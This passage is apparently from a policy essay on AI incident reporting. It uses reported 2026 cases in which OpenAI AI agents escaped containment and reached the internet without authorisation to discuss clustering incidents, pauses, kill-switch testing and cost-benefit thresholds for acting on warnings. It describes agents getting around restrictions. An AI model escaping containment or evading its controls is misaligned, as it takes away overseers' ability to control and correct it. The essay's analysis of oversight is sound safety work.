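*Clustering* matters for potential harm as well, because the risks of repeated attempts add up. It would also change how the September event is assessed. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since it announced better security in August, after the Hugging Face attack. The event itself was about 20 questions to a chatbot, but together with the July incident it is evidence that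 OpenAI's repairs were incomplete, which is a much stronger reason to investigate.

Deciding what counts as the same cause is difficult. Gomez and colleagues allow for technical causes, such as a shared software fault, and for causes in a model's capabilities or the setting where people use it. Under a broad reading, nearly every agent that has got around a restriction shares a cause with all the others, because each had the ability and a reason to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic's tens of thousands of episodes would then become a single, never-ending incident. A narrow reading would let a company avoid reporting by describing each fault slightly differently. The best practical test may be whether one repair would have prevented all the events in the group.

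Clustering across companies is harder still, because no company can see its rivals' logs. Even shared logs wouldn't always be enough. Gomez and colleagues note that intelligence agencies, journalists and auditors uncovered the Russian disinformation campaigns, and that developers' data would not have revealed the pattern.

### What should a high potential rating require?

A rating has little value unless it leads to action. A standard could require a company to report, to investigate, to pause, and to prove that it has repaired the fault before it restarts. Some of these duties are much more burdensome than others, so a standard should not attach all four to the same score.

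A short report is the easiest to justify. A standard could require a few basic facts within days in every serious case and allow longer for the explanation. OpenAI's disclosure framework of September 2026 sets targets of six business days for incidents ready to publish and 12 for those needing a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. More complex cases have no fixed deadline. That is understandable, but the most dangerous events are often among the most complex, so reports on them could take the longest to appear. OpenAI published its report on the September event after five days.

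Investigators should focus on the barriers that failed. For the September run, they should ask why the automatic stop didn't work and why nobody stopped the run manually sooner. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its slides against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The September event supports this warning, because the right person knew about the problem within minutes but the run continued for hours.

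The scope of a pause should depend on which other systems rely on the same barrier. OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. If those models relied on the same network restrictions, the wider pause was reasonable even though only one run had gone wrong. There would be less reason to pause a model that had no tools or ran on a separate network with different controls.

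OpenAI also committed to confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming before it restarted training. The model will not resume training, and the company plans a fresh run with further alignment improvements, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, told Bloomberg that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or patch the problem and restart quickly.

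An earlier case suggests what proof might look like. Before restoring access to a model that had misbehaved during long tasks, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This test is useful, but it covers only failures that someone has already seen, so it might not reveal a gap that no earlier agent had used. OpenAI also assessed the results itself.

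The automatic stop would be easier to test, because staff can trigger it on purpose. If it works in all of n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten successful trials would rule out only failure rates above about 26% (by the exact calculation), while 300 would rule out rates above 1%. The trials would have to resemble real conditions, and a stop that works in one data centre may not work in another. According to Stan, California's governor signed an executive order on 18 September directing state officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Without regular checks, a company could fail to notice that its switch was broken until it needed to use it.

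### False alarms and missed warnings

Any of these duties will sometimes fall on a company whose event wasn't dangerous after all. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the probability p that the warning is real, the loss L that would follow if everyone ignored it, the share s of that loss that the action would prevent, and the cost C of the action. Acting is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

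p × s × L > C, or p > C / (sL)

The table uses invented figures. Each share is the extra loss that an action would prevent after the cheaper actions above it.

| Action | Cost | Extra share of the loss prevented | Minimum p if L is $1 billion | Minimum p if L is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short report | $10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Investigation | $500,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Proof of repair before the affected system restarts | $6 million | 30% | 2% | 0.2% |
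| Pause of all similar systems | $50 million | 25% | 20% | 2% |

When the potential loss is ten times larger, the probability needed to justify each action is ten times smaller. A company can therefore use a potential severity score to decide how strong the evidence has to be before it acts. If two estimates of the loss differ by a factor of ten, the probabilities needed to justify a pause will also differ by a factor of ten.

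The earlier example of a company with 30,000 episodes shows how the duties could follow one another. About 1.8% of the episodes that the first reviewer flagged were grave. With a potential loss of $1 billion, that is enough to justify a report and an investigation, but not quite enough to require proof of repair. Suppose investigators then examined the flagged episodes, wrongly keeping 5% of the ordinary ones and missing 10% of the grave ones. About 99 episodes would remain, 24% of them grave, and a pause would become worthwhile. Many of these episodes would probably have the same few causes, so clustering them would prevent 99 separate pauses.

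False alarms can do more harm than the formula suggests. If most alerts lead to nothing, staff may stop taking them seriously, as controllers near Washington seem to have done with close encounters between aircraft. Safeguards are also a burden when no alarm sounds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring increased the computing needed during OpenAI's development work by 20%, and that pauses delay new products.

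Missed warnings are harder to count. One example came on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's staff let a test run continue despite an alert. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is easier to see afterwards, and it is fairer to judge the staff by what they could have estimated in June. But stopping one test run for a day or two would probably have caused very little disruption, so even a small chance of a serious attack would have justified it.

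A developer also has a reason to set the minimum probability too high, because it pays for a pause while other people may suffer most of the loss. If it expected to bear only 10% of a $1 billion loss, its own minimum would rise from 2% to 20% for proof of repair and from 20% to 200% for the wider pause. A company that considered only its own costs would therefore never choose the wider pause, even if it were certain of the danger.
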